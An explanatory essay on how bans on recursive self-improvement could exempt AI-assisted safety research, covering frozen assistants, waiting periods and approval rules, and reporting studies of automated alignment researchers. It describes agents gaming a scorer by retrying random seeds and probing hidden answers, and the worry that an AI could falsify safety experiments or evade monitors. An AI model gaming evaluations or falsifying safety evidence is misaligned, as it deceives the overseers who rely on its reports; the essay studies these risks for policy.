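# Rules that would let AI assist safety research without training its successors

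## The problem the exceptions are meant to solve

Recursive self-improvement is the process of AI systems helping to build better AI systems, which then help to build still better ones. Since 2024, scientists, legislators and campaign groups have called for rules to forbid or limit it, because they fear AI could advance faster than people can understand or control it. But AI safety researchers now use AI systems as assistants, and much of their work consists of changing AI models so that they behave better. A rule against AI improving AI can therefore also stop safety research, unless it has an exception that lets an AI system help with the research but does not let it help train its successors.

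Suppose that a safety team at an AI company wants to know whether training can stop a small language model from lying. The team gives the job to an AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps and runs programs as it goes. The agent would probably work like this:

1. It reads earlier research and proposes a design.
2. It writes a few hundred questions that the small model can answer correctly, and puts half of them in a setting that rewards a false answer, such as a sales pitch for a faulty car.
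3. It runs the small model on the questions and counts the lies. Say there are 40 in every 100 answers.
4. It writes several thousand examples of honest answers in similar settings.
5. It starts a training run that adjusts the small model on those examples.
6. It counts the lies again, on new questions, to see whether the model has become more honest or has only learned to recognise the test.
7. It changes the recipe and goes back to the fourth step, perhaps thirty times over a weekend, and then writes up the results.

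After that, people at the company read the report and may use the winning recipe on their next flagship model.

A ban on AI improving AI most obviously stops the training run, in which one AI system improves another. It probably also stops the weekend loop, because the agent decides alone what to try next. The training examples are a harder case because the agent only writes text, but that text determines what the small model becomes. Reading, asking questions and counting lies change no model, so only a ban on AI doing any AI research would stop them. People apply the recipe to the flagship themselves, but the recipe is an AI system's finding, and the model it improves may be the next research assistant.

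### Weights, training and the three roles of a model

A language model computes its output using millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which determine how it behaves. To set the weights, a training program shows the model a piece of text, has it predict the next word, and measures the error. For each weight *w*, the program then calculates a slope *g*, which is how fast the error would rise if *w* rose, and replaces *w* with *w* − *ηg*, where *η* is a small step size. This moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. A large training run repeats the process over trillions of words.

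Fine-tuning is the same procedure applied to a model that has already been through its main training. It uses a much smaller set of examples to push the model towards a particular behaviour, here honest answers. Inference means running the model to produce an answer from input text, which leaves its weights unchanged. The agent in the example reads, plans and writes code using inference alone, so its own weights stay fixed and only the small model's weights change.

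It helps to distinguish three roles. The research assistant does the work, the target model is the one under study, and a successor model is a later, more capable model from the same developer. One model can fill two roles. If the team asked the assistant to fine-tune a copy of itself, the same model would be both assistant and target. If the company then deployed the improved copy, that copy would also be a successor. An exception for safety research depends on keeping these roles separate in practice, which is harder than defining them.

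*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025), which grew out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants, describes two possible routes to self-improvement. Agents might find better algorithms and so become better at finding algorithms. Or the learning method might stay the same while models write training data, train on it, and become better at writing it. The paper treats both routes as speculative. The lying experiment is a small version of the second, except that one model writes the data and a different one learns from it.

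### How people have worded the restriction

The best-known wording comes from a meeting of Western and Chinese scientists in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* lists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao among the signatories. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* bars AI systems from copying or improving themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance", and the prohibition extends to building "new AI systems of similar or greater abilities".

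The lying experiment looks permissible under that text, because the small model is neither the assistant nor its equal. But Clymer and colleagues, summarising the same red line, write that no AI system should improve "itself or other AI systems" without approval and assistance, and "other AI systems" includes the small model. Neither version explains what counts as approval, and Clymer and colleagues say the criteria for it remain unclear.

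Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, went further in September 2026 and called for a ban on fully autonomous recursive self-improvement. According to BOL News, he argued that AI systems should not independently develop more capable successors if that could take them beyond meaningful human oversight. The ban would not cover the lying experiment, because the small model is not a successor and people set the task. The word "fully" weakens the ban, because a company could avoid it by having one employee glance at the agent's plan. Sceptics online also objected that governments would need a way to monitor training systems and computing infrastructure around the world.

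Democratic US congressman Ro Khanna, who represents Silicon Valley, announced on 28 September 2026 that he would introduce a Human Control Over AI Act. Stan's *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports* (2026) reports that the bill would outlaw recursively self-improving models until federal guardrails exist and a new agency approves the activity. The ban would also cover models that rewrite their own central goals or the controls people use to contain them and shut them down. Stan had not seen the bill, and CNBC had a summary from Khanna. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) describes the target slightly differently, as AI that is *capable* of improving itself and modifying its objectives without human input.

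I would normally be wary of reading much into a reporter's choice of words, but this one matters a lot. If the ban covers only what a model does, a company can keep its assistant and restrict its tasks, but if it covers what a model could do, the assistant itself may be unlawful, and then no procedure would make the lying experiment lawful.

The bill was still only a plan on 18 November, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The survey describes the bill's target as models "capable of" recursive self-improvement. In early December Khanna repeated his call for a global pause on such work as part of a US-China treaty but conceded that no comprehensive treaty would come soon under President Trump, according to EdexLive's *US lawmaker Ro Khanna urges global pause on AGI and self-improving AI*. Democrats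 won majorities in the Congress that sits from January 2027, but Trump, who said in September that the technology companies would police each other, can veto what it passes.

The competing Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would restrict work on an AI system according to how much computation went into training it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the bill in September 2026, and it went to committee in both chambers. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes the House version. During a pause, neither people nor agents could train, modify or fine-tune a system whose training took at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The lying experiment could go ahead on a small model but would stop on a flagship, even if people did every step by hand.

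The civil-society wording is the loosest. On 24 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly, three organisations published AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which urges governments to limit recursive self-improvement "until it can be done safely" and to agree on a common threshold that independent bodies can verify. The signatories object that companies now set, measure and judge their own limits. Four days later, Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that had signed the statement, gave a more exact condition in *We must pressure AI companies* (2026), backing the UN human rights chief's call for limits "until the research to make it safe has been done".

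Under Brakel's condition, the restriction ends when safety research succeeds. The case for exceptions is that if AI assistants make that research much faster, taking them away from safety teams prolongs the restriction. Someone who distrusts the assistants will answer that speed doesn't matter, because an AI system with its own goals could falsify the very experiments people would rely on to lift the restriction. Clymer and colleagues list this among their threats, and they advise developers not to let AI systems assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust those systems. Much of the disagreement over exceptions is about whether people can check an assistant's work with less effort than doing it themselves.

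### Five questions for any exception

An exception has to settle at least five things, and the lying experiment shows what is at stake in each.

1. **Which model may assist?** A rule can admit older models that people have had time to study and keep out the newest. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, floated a version of this on 30 November 2026: a wait of 60 to 90 days before powerful new models could help to develop their successors, as described in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. A rule can also require that the assistant be a frozen model, one whose weights stay fixed, although its prompts, tools and notes may change.

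2. **What may it touch?** The agent needs the small model's answers. It may also want to look inside, at the weights or at the activations, which are the values that arise within the model as it processes one input. Looking changes nothing in the model. Starting the training run does, and so a rule that allows the first and forbids the second cuts the experiment off halfway.

3. **Who approves?** The approver could be the researcher who wants the result, a colleague with no stake in it, or a government agency, as in Khanna's plan. It also matters what the approval covers. One signature for the whole study and a signature for each of thirty training runs are very different rules. Clymer and colleagues would have developers thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems, and by that standard a signature from someone who could not explain the run is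 worth little.

4. **How large may an experiment be?** Developers count training compute in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. As a rule of thumb, training costs about six FLOP per weight for each word fragment in the data. Fine-tuning a model of one billion weights on two million fragments therefore takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, roughly a billionth of the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill. There is a lot of room between those two figures, and a ceiling could go almost anywhere in it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit, also builds its draft international agreement around limits on compute.

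5. **How can anyone tell?** A company can say that its agent ran thirty honesty experiments, and an outsider has to decide whether to believe it. Under the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, as Rep. Whitesides's office describes it, federal evaluators could ask developers for internal figures on AI-driven development, including estimates of how much work no human reviewed. That is a power to measure and leaves the work itself lawful. Clymer and colleagues want tools inside the company as well, good enough to catch an agent that starts an unauthorised training run and robust against an agent that tries to evade them.

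The answers affect one another. A tight limit on size makes loose approval less alarming, and a strict rule on which model may assist is useless if nobody can check which model did.

### What "productive" and "hiding capabilities work" mean

Safety research stays productive under a rule if a team can still answer the questions it would have pursued without the rule, using no more time and staff than it can spare. The team's productivity can be compared with what it would be with unrestricted assistants and with none. Clymer and colleagues use a similar comparison to define the point at which agents automate most of a lab's research, which is when giving up the agents would reduce productivity more than laying off half the lab's engineers and researchers. A rule's effect can likewise be measured by how many people a safety team would have to lose to be slowed down as much.

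For the lying experiment, a single approval at the start might take an afternoon. Thirty approvals from someone who does not work weekends might stretch the work from two days to six weeks. A ban on the training run would let the team measure how often the small model lies but not learn how to stop it. The assistant also has to report results honestly, because faked numbers would make the work useless however quickly the team finished.

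Capabilities work is research that aims to improve what models can do or make them cheaper to train and run. A developer hides this work when it uses a safety exemption for a project that the restriction would have stopped if the project had been described accurately. Outsiders cannot read motives, so they have to judge by conduct. They can ask whether the team measured any safety property, whether the experiment was larger than the safety question needed, and which product the results went into.

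Honest safety work can also improve capabilities. A training recipe that stops a model from lying may also stop it from inventing facts, and customers will pay for that. This is not abuse of the exemption, because no one has hidden anything, but it still improves the next model. Such gains have to be judged separately from abuse, because an audit for false labels will not detect them.

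## What a frozen assistant can and cannot do for safety research

The simplest exception lets an AI system help with safety research only if it is a frozen model. A language model draws its output *y* from a probability distribution *p*(*y* | *c*; *θ*), where *θ* is the weights and *c* is the context, meaning all the text the model receives before it answers. Freezing fixes *θ* but lets *c* change, so a team can still improve the assistant's work, for instance by connecting it to a search tool or giving it recent papers.

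An exemption that relies on freezing has to define adapters as part of the weights. Engineers often fine-tune a model with a method called LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of extra numbers, called an adapter, that the model adds to them. For a block of 2,560 by 2,560 weights, or about 6.6 million numbers, a common size of adapter has about 82,000. Engineers correctly describe the original weights as frozen, but the adapter changes how the model behaves. The exemption also has to name the particular model. Otherwise, a developer could switch to a newer, better assistant every month without ever training one that was in use.

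### Three kinds of alignment research

Freezing the assistant does not determine what happens to the model under study, and different kinds of alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) do very different things to that model.

Much safety research involves no training. Evaluators measure how often a model misbehaves, and red-teamers attack it to provoke misbehaviour. Circuit analysts trace which internal parts produce a behaviour, theorists write proofs, and reviewers read the logs of AI agents for signs of trouble. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, describe a typical log review, which checked whether AI agents used as researchers had cheated. A program split the record of each agent's work into chunks, and Claude Sonnet 5, a model made by Anthropic, scored each chunk for suspicion from 1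 to 5. If any chunk scored 4 or above, Claude Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model, read the whole record. The review confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 records without training any model.

Some research trains a small auxiliary network without changing the model under study. The smallest such network is a probe, which takes the list of activations *h* at one point in the model and computes *σ*(*w*·*h* + *b*), a number between 0 and 1 that estimates, say, whether the model is lying. Only *w* and *b* need training, which for 2,560 activations means 2,561 numbers. A sparse autoencoder is larger. It is trained to rebuild the activations from a long list of features, only a few of which may be active at once, in the hope that a person will be able to name what each feature represents. With 40,960 features for the same 2,560 activations, it has about 210 million weights, roughly a twentieth as many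 as a model with four billion.

The remaining research requires training the model under study. It includes fine-tuning a model to stop it from lying, as in the first section's example, and unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge. It also includes experiments with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outcomes and can teach it to cheat for the reward.

A frozen assistant may do all of this because none of it changes the assistant. A carelessly drafted ban on AI-run training, however, would stop it from training even a probe.

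### The weak-to-strong experiment

Two studies from 2026, both involving Anthropic researchers, show what frozen assistants can do when they are also allowed to launch training runs. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, studied how people could supervise models smarter than themselves. A small model, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat (half a billion weights), stood in for the people and judged which of two chat replies was better. The researchers looked for ways to train a larger model, Qwen3-4B-Base (four billion weights), on those unreliable judgements.

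Each method's score was the share of the performance gap it recovered. The score is (*s* − *t*)/(*m* − *t*), where *t* is the weak teacher's accuracy, *m* is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct answers, and *s* is the strong model's accuracy after training on the teacher's answers. For example, if *t* is 60%, *m* is 80% and *s* is 75%, the score is 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best score was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel, each in its own isolated environment. The agents proposed ideas, wrote code, fine-tuned the strong model in runs of less than two hours, and sent its predictions to a server that scored them. They also posted findings on a shared forum. After five days and 800 agent-hours, their best score was 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

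That comparison favors the agents, who had many more hours than the two people and could submit as often as they liked. Some tried many random seeds and kept the one that happened to score highest. Some worked out hidden answers by changing one prediction and seeing whether the score rose. The researchers disqualified the cheating they found, then tried the agents' best two methods on new kinds of task. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics and made coding performance worse. The researchers also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a full-size commercial model, and it gained half a point, which is within the noise.

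The agents were frozen in practice, since Wen and colleagues describe no training of Opus 4.6 at any stage. The agents recorded what they learned over the five days in the forum and the shared code, and the training jobs they launched changed the Qwen models.

### Ten alignment failures and 28 human researchers

The study by Chen and colleagues, published in August 2026, is closer to everyday safety work. They chose ten known failures, including deception, flattering the user, leaking private information and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, they picked an open model with two to seven billion weights that showed it clearly. The deception part resembles the lying experiment. It uses Gemma, a two-billion-weight model that states facts correctly when asked plainly but contradicts them under pressure.

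Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent read a survey of earlier research, chose a method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any result. Another copy of Opus 4.8 then checked the training code and rejected it if it used benchmark data or text from a larger model. Once the code passed, the agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one data-centre chip, and a separate program scored the result. The ban on text from larger models matters for any exemption because it stops the assistant's abilities from being passed to the target. Most methods trained the target on its own answers, filtered by simple rules.

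On each benchmark, the researchers scored a method by the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. They combined the scores from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve on even one of them scored zero overall. They also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

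For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The best deception method closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks it targeted. It trained Gemma to give the same answer with and without pressure, and paired each false claim with a true one so that the model would not learn to contradict everything. The gains held when the researchers applied the agents' methods to models up to 4.7 times larger.

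For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety proposed 30 methods covering seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and could not revise it after seeing results. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

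Chen and colleagues rightly do not treat this as a fair comparison. The agents' figure is the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores, and a human researcher would not be expected to stop after one attempt. The check on general ability was also loose, and would usually have missed any drop smaller than 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following fell for all ten winning methods, by around ten points or more for five of them.

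Here too the agents were frozen. Each attempt began with a fresh session of Opus 4.8, which used a memory file to continue earlier work, and the paper describes no training of the agents. But all 1,601 of their methods were programs for training a target model, and just over half used ordinary fine-tuning on example answers. In two larger runs, twelve agents with eight chips each spent a week fine-tuning a 32-billion-weight model, and another twelve did the same with a 72-billion-weight model.

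### How far an assistant improves without training

Because the agents' weights never changed, these studies also give some idea of how much a model can gain from its context alone. The largest gain came from a sentence or two of instructions. Wen and colleagues suggested a different, deliberately vague starting point to each of the nine agents, such as looking inside the model or reweighting the data. Without these hints, the agents converged on a few similar ideas and, by Anthropic's account, scored a little under three times the human score of 0.23, compared with 0.97 with the hints.

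Giving the agents more instruction did not always help. A fixed workflow of proposing, planning, coding and testing made them worse, because it kept them from running a small test before committing to a large one. Chen and colleagues gave five agents five different ideas from human researchers and found no benefit, because within about 20 attempts the agents had drifted back to the same family of methods.

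Chen and colleagues also removed parts of the agents' equipment while they worked on flattery:

| Equipment | Share of the distance closed |
|---|---|
| Everything | 23.3% |
| No shared forum | 17.1% |
| No internet and no literature survey | 20.7% |
| No internet, but a survey written beforehand | 29.4% |

The table suggests that shared notes and a good reading list each add several points to a frozen model's score. But each row is a single run, and when the researchers repeated a condition, the results varied by more than the differences in the table.

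### Research without a score

Unlike both of those studies, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave the agents no score to raise. Its research questions came from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet made public. One paper studied how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how far people can control them, and its authors included researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute. The other sought a way to detect when the data fed to a model for tables has drifted beyond what the model can handle. For each question, an agent running Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model credits and time on rented chips. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for the conference.

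The personas paper scored 2 out of 6 and the tables paper 1, both clear rejections. The engineering was good. The agents read the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments without help. They also started with sensible ideas, close to the human authors' starting points, but abandoned them after weak tests on small, hand-picked or artificial data. The personas agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers rejected draft after draft, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Both agents left more than half of their model credits unspent.

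Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written them. The core team also acknowledges that it is known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. But a second attempt at the tables question, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same way, and Kirgis and colleagues have released the reviews and many of the logs.

Their study is relevant to freezing because they tried the obvious remedies that don't change the model's weights. Letting the model reason longer before answering helped, since earlier runs without reasoning were too poor to send to the graders. Rules requiring more exploration did not help, because the agents acknowledged the rules and later ignored them. The team also asked a newer model, Claude Fable 5, to redesign the agents' instructions and tools based on the early failures, with little success. They cite a test by the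 research group Epoch AI in which leading models kept notes on their mistakes over 30 attempts at a complicated board game but played no better.

This suggests that freezing the assistant limits research most where a project depends on judgement, because the proposed ways of improving judgement involve retraining. Kirgis and colleagues point out that an AI reviewer able to tell good research from bad could drive rapid progress through reinforcement learning, although their own reviewer may simply have rejected everything. Anthropic suggests that better weak-to-strong methods could train research agents to assess work that has no clear score. A freeze would also prevent some safety improvements to the assistant itself. Chen and colleagues want to train agents so that their reasoning is easier to monitor, and Wen and colleagues want to train them to produce ideas that people can follow.

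There is a case for freezing the assistant despite that drawback. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that even an honest assistant may produce safety research with serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice, leading a developer to believe wrongly that its next model is safe. The danger is greatest in work that is hard to check. Training an assistant to please a reviewer who misses such errors could make the errors more persuasive. A frozen assistant still makes them, and all its copies probably share the same blind spots, but it isn't rewarded for getting them past the reviewer.

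### What a ban on AI-run training would remove

Both Anthropic studies could have gone ahead under a rule that only froze the assistant, but a rule that also forbade AI systems to run training would have stopped them at the first experiment. The agents could still have read the literature, written the training code and audited the finished models. But every method in the ten-failure study required training a model before anyone could score it, as did all five methods that Wen and colleagues describe in detail.

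People could start the runs instead. The agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure in at most 48 hours, so someone would have to start a run about every 19 minutes, day and night. If reading the agent's short paper and launching the run took ten minutes, 150 launches would take 25 hours and cost $3,750 at the rate the study paid its human researchers. The five agents cost at most $960 in model fees over the 48 hours. Safety work would go on, but the people would cost about four times as much as the agents.

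The team might not need all 150 launches, however. Averaged over the ten failures, the best score reached about four-fifths of its final value in the first quarter of a run, which is fewer than 40 launches, or a long working day for one person. For two of the failures, Chen and colleagues also audited methods from different points on the leaderboard. In each audit, another model talked to the target, tried to provoke the bad behaviour, and scored the worst thing the target did from 1 to 10. For hidden instructions, the untrained model scored 8.7, a middling method 2.5 and the winner 2.1. For deception, the middling method did as well as the winner. With only four methods audited per failure, this is thin evidence, but it suggests that a rule that made each launch take more work would mostly cut the least useful launches.

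The project that a training ban would have affected least is the tables question in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, because its agent relied largely on statistics it computed from an existing model. That project also received the lowest grade. The personas agent, which had fine-tuned models of up to 14 billion weights, did slightly better.

Freezing an assistant also doesn't limit what it can research. The system that raised honesty scores would raise mathematics scores if someone replaced the benchmarks, and Kirgis and colleagues list several projects in which agents have already improved the training of small language models. A developer could agree to freeze its assistant and still use it for capabilities work under the cover of safety research.

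### Whether a frozen assistant goes stale

An assistant's training stops at some date, while the models it studies keep improving. The objection to using a frozen assistant is that after a year or two it will know nothing about recent methods and will be too weak to work on the newest models.

The loss of knowledge is the easier problem, because a frozen model can read new research. In the ten-failure study, copies of the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the literature survey, and the agents kept adding to it as they worked. One entry summarised a 2026 paper on how to stop a model from forgetting general skills during fine-tuning, and gave a recipe the agents could follow.

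The loss of relative ability is harder to offset. Chen and colleagues tested it by having Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Opus 4.8, which had received some initial alignment training but little of the rest. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, Sonnet 5 scores 156 and Opus 4.8 scores 158. Sonnet 5 could write training data but could not change the training method. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version it produced scored 65% on an alignment audit covering ten failures, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. The data set used to train that best version had only about 2,400 examples.

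The result is somewhat encouraging for frozen assistants. The two-point gap on the index is narrow, and the agent was working towards the same kind of audit that scored it, whereas Anthropic's full training had wider aims. Nobody has shown that an assistant can do the same for a much more capable model. Chen and colleagues also warn that harder failures may appear only when a model works for days at a time, which would make each experiment slow and expensive. An ageing assistant would probably struggle most as an examiner, because a much stronger model might recognise its tests and behave well during them.

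A developer can deal with staleness by replacing the assistant with a newer frozen model, perhaps after a waiting period in which people study it. But the experiment that best answers the objection is one that supporters of a restriction would want to stop. In it, Sonnet 5 wrote training data for a more capable model from the same developer, and Chen and colleagues set this up as a rehearsal for using current models to align their successors. Freezing Sonnet 5 would have made no difference. An exception meant to allow work on small open models but forbid experiments like this one has to restrict the target model as well as the assistant.

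Replacing one frozen assistant with another also allows a slower form of self-improvement. Wen and colleagues note that their agents' logs, which record every failed attempt, would be useful for training future research agents. A developer could freeze each assistant for the length of a project and train the next one on its logs without violating the freeze.

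## Waiting periods and age limits on the assistant

Waiting periods and age limits set a minimum time between the end of a model's training and its first use in capabilities work. Without this delay, a developer restricted to frozen assistants gives up very little, because it can switch to each new model the day training ends and immediately use it to work on the successor. Suppose a company finishes training a model on 1 March and has to wait 60 days. Until 30 April, its staff may test the model and, under most versions of the rule, use it for safety research, but they have to use an older model to help design the next one.

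Four versions of this rule were under discussion by December 2026, and Anthropic has adopted one of them. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Dario Amodei announced on 30 November that the company would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future ones. He wants the law to require a longer wait. The fourth of his five principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) is "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", where "full" means that models build their successors without any human intervention or understanding. He suggests a limit of 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could lengthen.

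*How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, suggests a much longer gap of perhaps nine months. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Anna Wang (2026) proposed a wait of 10 days that might rise to 90 and would block far more than capabilities work.

| Version | Clock starts | Length | What the new model may not do | What it may do meanwhile |
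|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's commitment | End of training, for a model that advances the frontier | 14 days | Research aimed at making future models more capable | Security, alignment and safety work, once Anthropic has cleared it for internal use |
| Amodei's proposed law | End of training, for a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities | 60 to 90 days at first | Enhance the capabilities of future frontier models | Anything else, safety work included |
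| AI Futures Project's age limit | End of training | About nine months | All AI research and development | Unsettled |
| Wang's rule | The day the developer files the model's weight hash with an auditor | 10 days, possibly rising to 90 | All internal work except safety testing | Safety testing |

### When the clock starts

"After training" is a vague starting point, because a developer trains a model in stages and can go on adjusting it for months. A company that wanted a short wait could declare training finished early and keep improving the model during the waiting period. Nobody would then have tested the final version for the full period.

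Wang's version closes this gap by applying the wait to a single checkpoint. The developer sends an auditor the hash of the checkpoint's weights, a short fingerprint that identifies them. A later checkpoint has a different hash and needs its own wait. Training can continue throughout, because Wang does not count further training of a checkpoint's own weights as internal use. She considered blocking the next checkpoint's training as well but decided against it, because developers would then save fewer checkpoints for testing, and researchers would keep finding better methods during the pause and be ready to apply them all at once when it ended.

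A developer that files a checkpoint every week would therefore never have to stop work, because it would always have an assistant that had just finished its waiting period and was only a little behind the newest one.

The rule also has to define which models trigger a wait. Anthropic's commitment covers models that advance the frontier, and the company decides which ones do. If a developer compares each model only with the one before it, ten upgrades of 5% could each seem too small to count but add up to a gain of 63%. Wang would compare each checkpoint with the last model that completed its wait, so small gains would accumulate until they triggered a new one. If any checkpoint triggers a wait, the whole model family would be covered. A developer that wrongly claimed an exemption would face a penalty, and a minimum capability level would exempt small, harmless models.

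The AI Futures Project's age limit applies to every model, so it needs no such judgement. The group mentions capping the assistant's score on a capability index instead, but considers this more complicated.

Wang also provides for emergencies. If one model is doing harm and the developer's newest checkpoint contains a fix that could stop it, the auditor could release that checkpoint early for that one incident. A standards body or legislature would then confirm or revoke the decision.

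### Which safety work the rules allow

*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes Amodei's fourth principle, under which a new model "cannot be used to enhance the capabilities of future frontier AI models" during the waiting period. The principle has no separate exemption for safety work, which is allowed because the ban doesn't cover it.

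Anthropic's commitment, which Häggström also quotes, bars research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has added an explicit exemption for security, alignment and safety work, which applies once a model has been cleared for internal use.

The two wordings could lead to different results. Suppose a new assistant runs the lying experiment from the first section and finds a recipe that would also make the next flagship more useful. Under Anthropic's wording, the work is clearly allowed because its aim is honesty. Under the proposed law, a strict regulator could object that using the recipe on the flagship enhances its capabilities. But the proposed law covers only future frontier models, so a new model could spend its waiting period improving small ones, whereas Anthropic's wording covers future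 models of any size.

The commitment also binds only Anthropic. If Anthropic sold access to a model during the 14 days, a rival could use that model for capabilities work that Anthropic's own staff had to postpone. A law could cover both companies.

The nine-month rule is harder to classify. The AI Futures Project's wording is that AI research may only be "conducted or assisted by AIs that were trained at least 9 months ago". Read literally, this would exclude a newer assistant from the lying experiment, because safety research on AI is AI research. The group would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complex or too easy to game. It also suggests a compromise: companies would spend a minimum share of their computing power on safety research and publish the results, and new models could work only there. A company that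 used this share for capabilities work would pay for all of it, while its competitors would benefit from the published results.

Wang's exemption is the narrowest. Until the wait ends, a checkpoint may not be used internally for anything "beyond safety testing". People could examine the new model for signs of deception, but read plainly, the rule would not let them ask it to run the lying experiment on another model. It is less clear whether the new model could help write its own tests.

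### How far behind the assistant falls

The effect of each wait on the assistant's ability can be estimated from time horizons. Researchers often describe an AI agent by its time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. If the best model's horizon doubles every four months, an assistant that is *L* months behind has a horizon shorter by a factor of 2^(*L*/4). The last column of the table assumes that the newest model has a 16-hour horizon.

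| Wait | Factor | Horizon of the permitted assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.08 | 14.8 hours |
| 60 days | 1.41 | 11.4 hours |
| 90 days | 1.67 | 9.6 hours |
| Nine months | 4.76 | 3.4 hours |

If one round of the lying experiment would take an engineer three hours, the nine-month-old assistant would complete a round slightly more than half the time, so someone would have to check its work after each round. The newest model could complete about five rounds in a row with the same odds. An assistant held back for 14 days would be almost as good as the newest.

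The doubling time matters most for the long wait. If horizons double every six months, the factor for a nine-month wait falls to 2.8, and if they double every three months, it rises to 8. For a 14-day wait, the factor stays between 1.05 and 1.11.

The formula also treats progress as smooth, although new models arrive in steps. Suppose a company finishes a model every four months, each with twice the horizon of the last. Under a 14-day rule, its researchers use an assistant with half the newest model's horizon for two weeks in every four months, and the newest model the rest of the time. Under a nine-month rule, their assistant is always two or three models behind, so its horizon is a quarter or an eighth of the newest model's. Averaged over time on a logarithmic scale, these reductions match the factors in the table.

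Two further assumptions probably make the gap look larger than it would be. The first is that the newest models would keep improving at the old rate under the rule, but a rule that worked would slow them down and narrow the gap. The second is that a longer horizon means better research. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, agents that had days to work abandoned good ideas too early, and nothing suggests that a model released a few months later would have had better judgement.

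The effect on safety teams depends on whether the rule also applies to their assistant. Under a nine-month rule with no exemption, safety and capabilities researchers both work with old assistants, so safety work gains more time but no advantage in tools. With an exemption, the safety team's assistant can handle tasks almost five times as long as the capabilities team's assistant can. With a 14-day wait, the difference is only about 8% on average, so the exemption does little to help safety work catch up.

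The reward for abusing the exemption also grows with the length of the wait. Under a 14-day rule, a capabilities team that passes its project off as safety research gets the newest model two weeks early, and few managers would risk a scandal for that. The false label would be worth far more under a nine-month rule. The AI Futures Project's doubts about exemptions therefore make sense for its own proposal, even if a small exemption to a short wait would do little harm.

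### How much time a wait buys

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematical statistician who writes about AI risk, considers a 14-day wait so inadequate that it left him nearly speechless. He assumes there will be six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's model, between the start of recursive self-improvement and the point at which the company can no longer stop its AI. If nothing progressed during each wait, the six waits would delay that point by 84 days. He thinks both assumptions are generous and suspects the real number of generations is far below six.

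By the same arithmetic, waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to between 12 and 18 months, roughly the "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes pacing could provide. But research would continue during a wait. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with AI help, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. So even if researchers gave up every AI assistant for 14 days, they would still make at least a week's normal progress. That cuts Häggström's 84 days to 42 at most, and the loss would be smaller still because researchers could keep using the previous assistant. This estimate could become too low if AI systems come to do most of the work.

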